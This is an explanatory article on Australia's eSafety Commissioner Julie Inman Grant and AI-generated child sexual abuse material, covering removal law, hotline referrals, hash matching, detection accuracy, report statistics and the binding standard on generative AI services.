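# Julie Inman Grant on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and its detection

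## Her office, the hotlines and the police before generative AI

Julie Inman Grant is Australia's eSafety Commissioner and heads the country's online safety regulator. Since 2023 she has argued that generative AI is making it harder to find abused children. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is images, video or other material that depicts the sexual abuse of a child. Synthetic CSAM is made wholly or partly with AI, and includes altered photographs of real children. Inman Grant says that synthetic CSAM overloads the people who look for real victims, that they struggle to tell it from photographs of actual abuse, and that AI developers must stop their products from making it. She worries about its effect on the existing system of complaints, hotlines, police referrals and digital fingerprint lists, most of which is older than the image generators.

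She came to the job from the industry she now regulates. According to eSafety's *Our Commissioner*, she began in Washington, in the US Congress and then the non-profit sector, and spent 17 years at Microsoft, finishing as global director for safety and privacy policy and outreach. At Twitter she set up the company's policy and safety programmes for Australia, New Zealand and Southeast Asia. Computerworld reported that she was running Adobe's government relations in the Asia-Pacific when the Australian government chose her to replace Alastair MacGibbon. The ministers for women and for communications announced the appointment on 23 November 2016 (Cash and Fifield, 2016). They also announced that the office would drop "Children's" from its name and take a lead role against the sharing of intimate images without consent.

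Inman Grant started work in January 2017, and the Australian Government's *eSafety Commissioner* directory entry lists her second term as running to 15 January 2027. In November 2026, she used the tenth anniversary of her appointment to ask for stronger powers to examine platforms and AI systems, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. McConvey (2026) had already called her the "outgoing" Commissioner that October in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*.

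### What the Online Safety Act allows

Her office's powers over CSAM come from the Online Safety Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022. They depend on Australia's National Classification Scheme, under which officials rate films and computer games. Material that would be refused a rating is "class 1", which includes CSAM and material that advocates terrorism. Section 106 of the Act deals with class 1 material, and sections 109 and 110 let eSafety send a removal notice to an online service or to the company that hosts it (Australian Government, 2021).

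eSafety's *Online Content Scheme* (2025), the office's guidance on these powers, gives the terms. The recipient has 24 hours, or longer if eSafety allows it, to take all reasonable steps to remove the material. The service can be anywhere in the world so long as people in Australia can reach the material. (For ordinary adult pornography eSafety can send a removal notice only if the service operates from Australia or the host is there.) Ignoring a notice can cost up to 500 penalty units. At the rate that applied until mid-2026, that came to A$156,500 for an individual and five times as much, A$782,500, for a company. Where a service has ignored removal notices and the problem recurs within a year, eSafety can order a search engine to drop its links to the material, or an app store to drop an app that spreads it. It can compel people to answer questions and hand over documents, and it can ask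 the Federal Court to stop a service altogether. The Act also provides for industry codes and standards, the route by which eSafety later placed binding duties on AI companies.

Mostly, though, the office makes informal requests, which it believes often get material removed faster than formal notices do. Its scheme for intimate images shared without consent received 7,267 reports in 2023–24. In a submission to a Senate committee, eSafety (2024) said informal action under that scheme succeeded over 80% of the time. This is some evidence for the approach, but the figure is the office's own and covers a different kind of complaint.

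eSafety can use these powers to get a picture off a website, but the police are responsible for investigating the making of the picture and the exploitation of the child. The police also handle victim identification, which means establishing who and where the child is.

### The path of one report

A person in Australia who finds a web page that seems to show the sexual abuse of a child can complain to eSafety through a form on its website. They can do so anonymously, according to eSafety's *Illegal and restricted online content*, but should include the full web address so that an investigator can find the material. Companies and government departments can complain in the same way, and eSafety can also investigate without a complaint.

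An investigator then classifies the material on the page, giving priority to CSAM and the other worst class 1 material. The investigator has to decide whether the material has been, or probably would be, refused classification, and can ask the Classification Board for advice if in doubt. One part of the test covers any depiction of someone who "is, or appears to be, a child under 18", if it would probably offend a reasonable adult. The test doesn't require anyone to establish the child's name or true age, or that the child exists.

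eSafety's next step depends on where the server is. If it is in Australia, eSafety tells the police first, and orders the host to remove the material only once it is certain that doing so will not compromise their investigation. If the server is in a country whose hotline belongs to INHOPE, the International Association of Internet Hotlines, eSafety refers the material through that network, and the hotline and police there deal with it. In the few remaining cases, eSafety informs the Australian Federal Police (AFP).

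Section 224 of the Act requires eSafety to notify an Australian police force of sufficiently serious material, which ordinarily includes CSAM. The section also allows eSafety to refer material to another body if it has an agreement to that effect with a police chief. Under a memorandum of understanding with the Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation (ACCCE), which the AFP leads, eSafety notifies INHOPE instead of sending a formal notice or referring the matter to Australian police. It also has memoranda with the AFP and with every state and territory force.

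If the page also holds a clue to who the child or the offender is, that goes to the ACCCE, whose staff assess it and work out which police should act. Removing the image and rescuing the child are separate jobs that may fall to different countries. If a photograph of a child in Perth is on a Dutch server, the Dutch hotline can get it removed, but police in Australia can't rescue the child until they learn of her.

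Police describe the same division of labour. ACCCE's *Reporting Abuse and Exploitation* (2021), a fact sheet for the public, directs reports of crimes to law enforcement and requests for removal to eSafety. *Removal of inappropriate, offensive or illegal content*, from the AFP-led education programme ThinkUKnow, says eSafety works through INHOPE on material overseas and with Australian police on material in Australia.

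### The hotlines abroad

A hotline takes reports of suspected CSAM, assesses them, and seeks the material's removal or passes the reports to police. INHOPE connects the national hotlines, which refer material to one another and follow a common code of practice. eSafety, the Australian member, is unusual because it is a regulator. Many of the other hotlines are charities or industry bodies with no power to issue fines.

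INHOPE's British member is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity. Its analysts take reports from the public, search for CSAM themselves, and give technology companies lists of fingerprints of confirmed images. The US member is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit. Its role is unusually large because American law requires online companies to report the CSAM they find to its CyberTipline. NCMEC makes those reports available to police in the country concerned, including Australia. Because eSafety also belongs to INHOPE, it has a standing channel to both bodies for material on British or American servers.

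### How hash matching works

Removing one copy of an image does little good if many others remain, so the standard approach is hash matching. Software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each file and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known material. In a release carried by Medianet (2023), eSafety explained that "known" material is material that child protection organisations and police have already identified and verified, and that continues to circulate.

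A fingerprint can be exact or perceptual. An exact one depends on every bit of the file, so any change produces an unrelated value. A perceptual one depends on what the picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar values. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, is the best-known perceptual system.

A simplified example shows the difference. A program lays a grid of 16 squares over a picture and writes 1 for each square brighter than the picture's average and 0 for each darker one. These 16 digits are the perceptual fingerprint. Two pictures match if their fingerprints differ in two digits or fewer. An analyst has assessed one image and put both of its fingerprints on the list. Three more files then arrive.

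| File | Exact fingerprint | Perceptual fingerprint | Digits that differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed image | 7f3a | 1100 1010 0111 0001 | – | On the list |
| Exact copy | 7f3a | 1100 1010 0111 0001 | 0 | Both catch it |
| Resized copy | c209 | 1100 1010 0101 0001 | 1 | Only the perceptual one catches it |
| New image | 51be | 0110 0011 1100 1001 | 8 | Neither catches it |

Real fingerprints are much longer, but the logic is the same. The new image differs in eight of 16 digits, about what chance would give for two unrelated pictures. A more precise comparison would not help, because both methods measure closeness to something on the list and nobody has added this image. Inman Grant told senators in 2024, in eSafety's *Senate Standing Committee Opening Statement*, that the police or the public must notify NCMEC or her own office of an image before they can hash it. A freshly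 generated image has not yet been reported or hashed, which is one source of the strain she has warned about.

For new material, the alternative is software that estimates what a picture shows. Wolbers, Cubitt and Cahill (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse*, reviewed 33 studies from 2010 to early 2024 for the Australian Institute of Criminology. Detecting CSAM was the most common purpose, and the tools tended to combine an estimate of age with a detector for nudity or pornography. Of the studies, 28 tried to evaluate a tool, but their measures differed too much for the reviewers to compare them, and only seven tested a tool in anything close to real conditions. Among the tools for helping investigators, the strongest result came from software that matches victims and offenders across files. On authentic CSAM, it made 93.8% to 98.8% of the true matches, with a false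 match rate of 1% to 5%. None of the 33 studies looked at offenders' use of AI.

The Australian Federal Police and Monash University run the AiLECS Lab, which collects ordinary childhood photographs with their owners' consent, according to eSafety's *Generative AI and child safety* (2025). Researchers will use the photographs to train software to recognise safe pictures of children, as a step towards recognising unsafe ones.

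### Synthetic, altered and drawn images in law

A wholly synthetic image shows a child who does not exist, although its maker may have used pictures of real victims to produce it. An altered photograph is a picture of a real child, perhaps an ordinary family photo of the child fully clothed, that someone has turned into a sexual image. Drawn and animated material is much older than either and is not usually mistaken for a photograph.

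These are very different things to an investigator. An authentic image may show a child who needs rescue. An altered photograph also shows a real child, whom the image itself may harm, but the abuse it depicts may never have happened. Investigators may find no real person behind a wholly synthetic image.

Australian law gives the distinction much less weight. The classification test covers anyone who "appears to be" a child, and eSafety told the Senate committee that the scheme does not separate real material from synthetic. Wholly synthetic images and altered photographs can therefore both be class 1 material, subject to the same removal notices as a photograph of abuse. A real child in an altered photograph also has a remedy under the scheme for intimate images, which applies whether or not the picture has been altered. That scheme covers posting an image and threatening to post it, but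 not creating it.

Creating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a matter for the criminal law. The federal Criminal Code defines child abuse material to include representations of a person who appears to be under 18, so a defendant cannot avoid liability merely by showing that no real child was involved. Inman Grant noted in her 2024 statement that the Code already dealt with CSAM separately from the sexual deepfakes bill then before the committee.

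Drawings fall under the same provisions. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008) the Supreme Court of New South Wales upheld a conviction over sexual cartoons of child characters from *The Simpsons*, holding that a fictional character could count as a "person". Drawn work is somewhat more open to argument under the classification scheme, because classifiers must consider its literary, artistic or educational merit, and a drawing or comic is more likely to have some.

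eSafety had been thinking about fakes for some time before the image generators arrived. In January 2020 it published a position statement, *Deepfake trends and challenges*, on how people make deepfakes, what harm they do, how to spot one and what the office could do for victims. Inman Grant credits this early work for the fact that "each of our complaints schemes covers synthetically generated material". The dates fit, since parliament passed the Online Safety Act the following year. For CSAM the credit looks generous all the same. The words "is, or appears to be, a child" come from the National Classification Code, which is years older than the position statement, and they would have caught a synthetic image whether or not anyone at eSafety had studied deepfakes. Her claim is more plausible for the schemes on cyberbullying of children and abuse of adults, which do not depend on the Code.

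## The 2023 and 2024 warnings about investigators and detection

In August 2023 Inman Grant disclosed that her office had begun receiving reports of AI-generated CSAM. That month it also received its first complaints about students using AI to make sexual images of other students. She gave no numbers. She told Information Age that synthetic CSAM could complicate investigations "by making it impossible for victim identification experts to distinguish real from fake".

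She made the argument in full a year later, before the Senate committee examining the bill on sexual deepfakes. In her opening statement, which eSafety published, she treated workload as the basic problem. Investigators at her office, the hotlines and the police have limited time, and every synthetic image that reaches them takes up some of it. She wanted them to spend that time finding real children.

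Inman Grant thought nothing could sort the images before a person had to look at them, which made this problem worse. She said detection software was "lagging significantly behind" the free tools for making deepfakes. The images were hard to tell from real ones by eye, and they rarely carried a visible or hidden label recording that AI made them. Hash lists didn't help either, because offenders can make and share new images faster than anyone can report, assess and fingerprint them. She told senators that synthetic material was already overwhelming investigators and hotlines.

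Her point about hash lists also applies to new photographs of real abuse, which aren't on any list either, so hash matching never found newly abused children directly. It filtered out known material and left investigators with the unmatched files, some of which showed children nobody had looked for yet. Those files now include new synthetic images, so an unmatched file is a weaker sign that a child is in danger. Later copies are less of a problem because, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the charity adds realistic synthetic images to its hash list once its analysts have confirmed them.

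### Two ways to be wrong

An investigator with an unfamiliar image can mistake a synthetic child for a real one. Police then search for someone who does not exist, while a real child waits longer for help. The investigator can also mistake a real child for a synthetic one, in which case nobody looks for the child and the abuse may continue. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes both errors and warns that sorting the images delays help for children in immediate danger.

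A police force that treats every doubtful image as real will rarely abandon a child, but it will run more pointless searches as synthetic images multiply. Setting doubtful images aside would save that time but risk abandoning a real child. Most people would accept many wasted searches to avoid that, which is why synthetic CSAM affects police mainly by adding to their workload.

A search that starts from a synthetic image can still be worthwhile, because if the image is an altered photograph, there is a real child to find, and the person who altered it may know her. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports more than 275 identified direct victims of synthetic CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender had direct access to the child.

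In 2025 eSafety wrote that investigators "chase after the safety of synthetic children" while real ones remain in harm's way. It cited the IWF's finding that some synthetic images are visually indistinguishable from authentic ones. That is good evidence that investigators could mistake a synthetic child for a real one, but it doesn't show how many searches they have wasted, and eSafety gave no count. eSafety also cited anecdotal evidence from Stanford researchers that some offenders try to pass real material off as AI-made.

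Police have also described difficulties with AI-generated CSAM, though not always the one Inman Grant described. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, supported an operation by 19 countries against a group distributing wholly AI-generated CSAM. It led to 25 arrests and identified 273 suspects. According to the IWF, Europol found the case "exceptionally challenging for investigators" because some countries had no law against such material. Australian police don't have that problem, since the Criminal Code covers material depicting a person who only appears to be a child. American investigators do have to tell synthetic images from pictures of real victims, as Inman Grant described, and Gülen (2025) reported that the Cyber Crimes Center of the US Department of Homeland Security was using AI to do so.

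The second error can also happen in court, where a defendant may claim that an authentic recording of abuse is a deepfake. The IWF considers such claims limited in CSAM cases so far. *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* treats the dismissal of authentic evidence as a serious risk wherever courts can't verify a recording.

### How much synthetic CSAM there is

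The most frequently quoted figures come from NCMEC, which received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These are counts of reports, not images or children, and "involving" is a broad term.

Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026) that NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI". A company may tick it because a user made synthetic CSAM or typed a request for some, or because the company found old photographs of abuse in data it was about to train a model on. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated images. Six months later, Bloomberg established that Amazon had been scanning training data and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

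Amazon reviewed all 1,098,047 of its 2025 reports and found that 99.6% were false positives. Only 4,376 were CSAM of any kind, and the company retracted the rest. NCMEC divides the 2025 reports roughly as follows:

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Use of an AI tool on an existing CSAM file | 145,000 |
| Attempts to generate CSAM | 30,000 |
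| CSAM in training data, from other companies | 12,000 |
| Making or possessing synthetic CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 |

About three-quarters of the 1.5 million reports came from companies checking training data. Without Amazon's reports, around 400,000 remain, and the smaller categories account for only about 330,000 of those. *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Childlight, a child safety institute, used the 400,000 total in November 2026. That total is still about six times the 2024 figure of 67,000, but the 2024 figure may have the same flaw. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, and if it ticked the box on those as well, they make up almost half of the 2024 figure.

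NCMEC's count of files is more useful. Its staff labelled over 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The CyberTipline received 61.8 million files in 2025 alone, according to NCMEC's first look at that year's data. Even if all 158,000 had arrived that year, they would be about 0.3% of the total, though the staff will have missed some. The companies that sent the files had marked just over 11,000 as AI-generated, so NCMEC's staff identified most of the AI-generated files themselves. This supports Inman Grant's complaint that synthetic images arrive without labels.

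Her own office's figure is harder to use because eSafety published a percentage without the counts. It recorded a 218% rise in reports of AI-generated material from 2023 to 2024, so reports slightly more than tripled, but that could be a rise from 11 to 35 or from 1,100 to 3,500.

The IWF's figures are the most solid of these because its analysts have seen each image they count and judged it criminal. In 2025 it recorded 4,586 AI-generated still images, 1% of the 449,298 images it confirmed as CSAM. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* also reports 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before. Stills and videos totaled 8,029 in 2025 and 15,036 over the two years, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them stills. The number of stills therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose.

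*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. (The IWF's own report on 2025 gives 4,586.) The growth is real, but 2025 was a low year for still images, and the total for the first half of 2026 was below that for all of 2024. The IWF also cautions that its totals partly depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

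Much of the growth elsewhere is in material that nobody would mistake for a photograph. INHOPE's *Hotlines Report Sharp Increase in Synthetic and AI-Generated Imagery* (2026) describes a 2,000% rise in virtual content since 2023 at some hotlines, mainly in animated, computer-generated or stylised imagery, and not all of it is illegal. Analysts still have to open each item and decide whether it breaks the law, so the finding supports Inman Grant's warning about workload. It gives little support to her warning about confusion, because police won't search for a child on the basis of a cartoon.

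"Overwhelms" was a strong word for 2024, and it still looks too strong as a description of volume alone. But these percentages probably understate the burden, because many of the files reaching the hotlines are copies of known material, which software can recognise. It would be fairer to compare synthetic images with previously unseen authentic images, which need a person's judgement, but none of these bodies publishes that ratio.

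Surveys can pick up abuse that never reaches a hotline. In early 2026 the Australian Cybercrime Observatory surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 about online sexual victimisation before they turned 18. At least one in 25 had experienced victimisation involving AI or had a close friend who had, according to Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse* (2026), a summary on the website of an independent MP who has campaigned on the issue. AI was involved in 26% of cases where someone shared sexual images without consent. Girls had higher rates of victimisation overall, but AI was involved in 26.6% of boys' victimisation and 9% of girls'.

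The one-in-25 figure includes friends, so the share of young people who were victims themselves must be smaller, and several friends can report the same victim. The survey also relies on teenagers knowing that AI was involved. It doesn't estimate how many images exist, but it suggests that much of the harm falls on identifiable Australian children, many of whom will never appear in an international hotline's statistics.

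### Telling real from synthetic

Later testing supports Inman Grant's claim that detection tools lag. *The Synthetic Media Shift (2026)* tested existing detectors on 10,866 AI-generated images that had circulated online between 2023 and 2025, mixed with an equal number of real ones. In each successive period, the detectors mistook a larger share of the synthetic images for real ones, the error that wastes police time, while their rate of false alarms on real images stayed fairly steady.

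One reason is that a detector learns the traces of the generators it was trained on. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors also pick up accidental differences between the real and synthetic pictures in their test sets, and then fail on generators they weren't trained on. The team built a set of 1.43 million images, with synthetic ones from 42 generators, to remove those differences.

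People do not do much better. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, showed difficult examples to 165 people, who were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognised only 20% of the synthetic faces as synthetic.

Professionals are better at spotting AI-generated images when they have time to look. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested 32 US government intelligence analysts, who could study each picture for as long as they liked. Their accuracy was 72% at first and rose by 9 percentage points after a 30-minute lesson on the typical faults of AI images, mostly because they called fewer real photographs fake. Earlier training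 experiments had tended to make people suspicious of all images, including real ones. However, the analysts took the test in 2024, and image generators have improved since.

Accuracy on real images matters most for victim identification. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation (2025)*, people judging everyday scenes correctly identified about 80% of the real images and 58% of the synthetic ones. Suppose a hotline whose staff are equally accurate receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are synthetic, as at the IWF in 2025. They would correctly identify 58 of the 100 synthetic images but also label about 1,980 of the 9,900 real ones synthetic. Of all the images they labeled synthetic, 97% would show a real child, so dismissing images on that basis would be disastrous. Even with a much better detector, a person would still need to check the results.

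None of these experiments used CSAM, and hotline analysts have experience that the participants lacked. But some of that experience is familiarity with known victims. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, writes in the foreword to *Harm without limits* that its experts can often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. This works only for children whose abuse is already on record, not for unidentified children, whom the police most need to find. The IWF also reports that a polished look, which once gave synthetic images away, is no longer a reliable sign. Inman Grant's "impossible" of 2023 was an overstatement as a general claim, but it is close to true for photorealistic pictures of unfamiliar children.

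Australia's main joint project on detection addresses a related problem. People donate their childhood photographs to the AiLECS Lab for a dataset called My Pictures Matter, which accepts only pictures free of child nudity, illegal activity, violence and abuse. Training software on these pictures avoids the need to collect CSAM, which researchers can't freely do, or to scrape family photographs without permission, which would wrong the children in them.

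If the software works, investigators could review the worst files on a seized computer first, and some could spend less time looking at abuse. That would ease the workload Inman Grant described. But the software only separates safe pictures from unsafe ones, so investigators would need other tools to determine whether an unsafe picture shows a real child or a synthetic one.

### The objection that there is no real victim

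eSafety says wholly synthetic images cause harm even though no child was there, and it calls some people's view that they harm nobody a dangerous misconception. It says the images can resurface indefinitely, that survivors suffer again when they see synthetic versions of their own abuse, and that such material makes child abuse seem less serious.

The first two points are strong for images that depict real children, but weaker against the objection as its defenders would put it, which concerns children who never existed. For those images, eSafety has the arguments about attitudes and investigators. An image of a child who never existed can take up the time of someone searching for a real one, even if it has no effect on the person who made it, but only if it is realistic and reaches other people.

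*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) responds to the more careful version of the objection, which the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri made in 2018, before the current generators. They argued that sexual material made without any real child may not be inherently harmful and might prevent abuse by giving some people another outlet. Ó Ciardha and colleagues answer that, in practice, the material is often not separate from real children. One widely used training dataset contained links to CSAM, and developers trained early versions of a popular image generator on it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also reject the comparison with supervised drug treatment, in which a clinician controls the dose, because people use synthetic CSAM privately and without limit.

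It is harder to establish whether the material makes its users more dangerous. The IWF cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children, in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with children after viewing CSAM. But the respondents already used CSAM, there was no comparison group, and the survey predates the image generators, so it can't show that viewing caused the contact or that synthetic images would. Ó Ciardha and colleagues acknowledge older population studies that associated wider access to pornography, including CSAM, with lower rates of sexual offending, but point out that those were not controlled experiments either.

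They do not rule out that carefully controlled synthetic material, which depicts no real child and draws on no images of one, could help some people avoid offending. They distinguish this from the CSAM now in circulation, and ask for "extraordinary evidence" for the claim that the circulating material is harmless. That burden of proof is reasonable, given how much of the material involves real children. It leaves open whether wholly synthetic images raise the risk of contact abuse, lower it or have no effect.

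## From advice to binding duties on AI developers, 2023 to mid-2025

Inman Grant wants AI companies to stop synthetic CSAM before anyone makes it. She told the Senate committee in 2024 that Australia should "feel justified putting the burden on AI companies themselves" to engineer misuse out of their products. "We will not arrest our way out of these challenges," she said in the same eSafety statement. Many victims who complain to her office would rather have the picture taken down than pursue a prosecution, though this applies more to intimate images than to CSAM, where police often also have a child to find.

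eSafety can order a website to remove an image only after someone has posted it and someone else has found it. In August 2023, Inman Grant warned in the eSafety Commissioner's *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI* that relying on removal alone could become "a huge game of whack-a-troll". AI developers can act earlier because they choose what a model is trained on and which requests it refuses.

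This argument from control is easiest to accept for nudify services. Inman Grant said it was hard to conceive of a purpose for them "outside of the nefarious", so lawful users would lose very little if these services were made safe. The argument is harder to apply to a general-purpose image generator, where the same abilities are used for millions of ordinary requests. In its 2025 paper on generative AI and child safety, her office still places primary responsibility on the people who choose to commit abuse.

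### Five companies out of 15,000

Inman Grant cited a figure from NCMEC as evidence that companies were not doing this voluntarily. Only five AI companies had reported AI-generated material to NCMEC, out of an estimated 15,000 in the United States in 2023.

That is one in 3,000, but it is a poor measure of neglect. Most AI companies don't generate images, so a firm that forecasts electricity demand, for example, has no synthetic CSAM to report. American law also doesn't oblige companies to look for it. It would be more useful to compare the five with the number of companies whose products make or alter pictures, which she didn't give. Five would be a quarter of the total if there were 20 such companies, but only about 3% if there were 150.

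Even then, a company that files no reports might have safeguards that work, or it might not be checking. A large number of reports doesn't prove that a company is careful either, as Amazon's retracted reports showed.

Two other facts in her statement are better evidence. Social media platforms made 70% of the reports of AI-generated content, which means much of the material was found only after it had reached them. Their large audiences and years of scanning experience would raise their share in any case. None of the sites or apps using open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, had reported any CSAM. Some of those services exist to make sexual images, so their lack of reports is much harder to excuse.

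### What she asks of developers

The August 2023 position statement dealt mostly with how a company should run itself. It recommended properly resourced safety teams, age checks, pre-release attempts to make a product misbehave, a way to refer cases to police and hotlines, and outside audits. By June 2025, eSafety had a list of five steps that focused more on the product itself.

The list starts with training data, from which developers should remove CSAM so that they don't build a model partly on the abuse of real children. Hash matching will miss any CSAM that hasn't already been identified. Developers should also keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content, to limit a model's ability to combine the two. Neither precaution does much to stop users from altering a photograph of a child, because the child's image comes from the user and not from the training data.

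Visible or hidden watermarks and labels would help investigators sort synthetic images from authentic ones. But a label shows how someone made an image, not who is in it. An altered photograph of a real child could correctly carry an AI label, and police would still need to find the child. A missing label also doesn't prove that an image is authentic.

Usage rules give a company grounds to close an account, and they deter people who don't want to lose theirs. They do little unless the company enforces them, so eSafety pairs them with reporting channels and, where possible, automatic detection. User reports can catch images the filters miss, but not CSAM that its maker keeps private.

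eSafety also wants companies to review their products repeatedly, because people find new ways to misuse them after launch. A developer can correct the version on its own servers, but it can't correct copies that other people have already downloaded.

The remaining step is openness with regulators, users and researchers, the only one of the five that eSafety does not describe as closely aligned with the binding duties on high-risk generative AI services. To get this openness, eSafety relies mainly on a separate power to make companies answer questions about safety. Where a developer won't act, it also asks search engines to drop sites built to produce CSAM and app stores to remove nudify apps.

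### How the advice became law

The Online Safety Act let industry try first to write the binding rules. In April 2022 Inman Grant asked representatives of eight online industry sections to draft codes for class 1 material. They delivered drafts on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and revised them by the end of March 2023. She accepted five, rejected two and reserved judgement on the one for search engines, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects two sectors' commitments to reduce illegal and harmful content*.

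Inman Grant said in a release carried by Medianet that the search engine code was "not fit for purpose" because search companies were building generative AI into their products. The industry rewrote the code and she registered the new version. The eSafety Commissioner's *Harnessing data and digital technology interim report*, a submission to the Productivity Commission, says that only two of the eight codes and standards on class 1 material, including the search engine code, have measures specific to generative AI.

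The other is the Designated Internet Services Standard, which Inman Grant wrote after refusing the industry's draft. The Act allowed her to do this because she decided that the industry's draft lacked "appropriate community safeguards". The eSafety Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) records a month of public consultation from 20 November 2023, with extensions for anyone who asked. The consultation drew 51 submissions on her draft and a companion standard for messaging, gaming and dating services, and eSafety identified about 200 issues in the feedback.

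Inman Grant signed the final text, the eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), on 19 June 2024. It took effect on 22 December. eSafety said it would wait another six months before enforcing it, except in cases such as serious or deliberate breaches.

### Which services it covers

"Designated internet service" is a catch-all for websites and apps that the Act doesn't treat as social media, messaging or on-demand services. The Standard applies to a foreign service to the extent that people in Australia use it. The Standard also covers terrorist material and extreme violence, and its term "child sexual exploitation material" includes somewhat more than CSAM.

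A "high impact generative AI" service lets people produce material with a machine learning model and could produce synthetic content that would be rated X18+ (explicit sex between adults) or refused classification. A service falls outside this category if its controls make that risk "immaterial". Under the eSafety Commissioner's *Phase 1 Standards (Class 1A and 1B Material) Regulatory Guidance* (2024), an immaterial risk has either insignificant consequences or a very low likelihood. eSafety considers the consequences of generating CSAM almost always significant, so a company has to show that its service is very unlikely to generate it. For a general-purpose model, the guidance recommends fingerprint matching and classifiers on the training data, users' prompts and the model's outputs.

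This is the most sensible part of the Standard. A company that builds in good safeguards leaves the category and avoids most of its duties, which gives companies a reason to adopt Safety by Design. Unfortunately, the company makes the first judgement about its own risk, and the guidance does not quantify "very low". Even general-purpose services that ban this material typically carry some risk of people getting round the safeguards, according to the guidance. eSafety can demand the company's risk assessment, and companies must notify it of new features that would significantly increase the risk.

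A "model distribution platform" makes machine learning models available and lets its users upload them. Its duties are lighter, as this comparison shows:

| Duty concerning CSAM | High impact generator | Model distribution platform |
|---|---|---|
| Ban it in the terms of use and enforce the ban | Yes | Yes, and require uploaders to reduce the risk from their models |
| Deter and disrupt attempts to make or share it | Yes | Yes |
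| Provide a way to complain, and investigate complaints | Yes | Yes |
| Notify an expert body of new CSAM on the service | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and remove known material | Yes, with exceptions | No specific duty |
| Prevent the model from producing it | Yes | No |
| Test models regularly and correct faults | Yes | No |
| Make the model's outputs distinguishable as AI-generated | Yes | No |

The Standard places light duties on some services that have considerable influence over what people can make. It treats a company that supplies pre-trained models for other businesses to build into their products as an "enterprise" service, which it classes as low risk. A platform that lets visitors run an uploaded model on the site counts only as a distribution platform, so the duties to test models and prevent outputs don't apply to it. That looks like a gap, because a visitor typing a request would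 see little difference between that site and an ordinary generator.

The eSafety Commissioner's *Fact sheet* (2024) lists the enforcement options for a breach: formal warnings, infringement notices, enforceable undertakings, injunctions and civil penalties. A court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

### One generator and the site that hosts its model

A small overseas company might run an image generator that Australians can use, with terms that ban CSAM but no filters. The risk of it generating CSAM would not be immaterial, so the company would be a high impact generator. It would have to add controls that prevent such outputs, test the model regularly and make its images distinguishable as AI-generated.

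If a user in Brisbane then asks for CSAM, the service must detect the request, act on it and show a prominent message about the risk and criminality of what the user is seeking. If the service still produces an image, the company must remove it and adjust the model or its safeguards. It must close the account of a user who repeatedly breaks the rules. Since the image is new, the company must also notify an expert body such as NCMEC. It must tell the police if it believes the image is evidence of a serious and immediate threat to someone in Australia.

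The company got its model from a site where anyone can upload one. That site's terms must require the uploader to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk of the model producing CSAM. If someone complains that Australians are using the model to produce CSAM, the site must investigate, and once it knows the complaint is true it must take "appropriate action", which could mean restricting access to the model. The site has no express duty to test the model beforehand, so it might not notice that an uploader ignored the terms until someone complains.

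### Scanning, encryption and open models

Privacy and digital rights groups generally supported direct regulation of CSAM, but they were alarmed that the draft had no explicit exception for end-to-end encryption, which keeps a message or file unreadable to the company carrying it. Without an exception, a duty to detect known material might have forced a company to weaken encryption for everyone. Large companies and their trade associations shared the concern.

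eSafety changed the text. A provider need not create a systemic weakness, build a new ability to decrypt, or make its encryption less effective. It also need not use a detection system that is technically infeasible or not reasonably practicable. In all these cases it must take "appropriate alternative action". Child protection groups had pulled the other way, fearing that an exception which took cost into account would let platforms neglect children's safety.

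The critics had also wanted the feasibility exception to cover the separate duty to deter and disrupt misuse, but the final text did not extend it. For that duty, the text requires technology only "if it is appropriate" and tells companies to consider proportionality. The explicit protection for encryption appears only in the sections on detecting known material, so an encrypted service could reasonably have asked for the same wording in both places.

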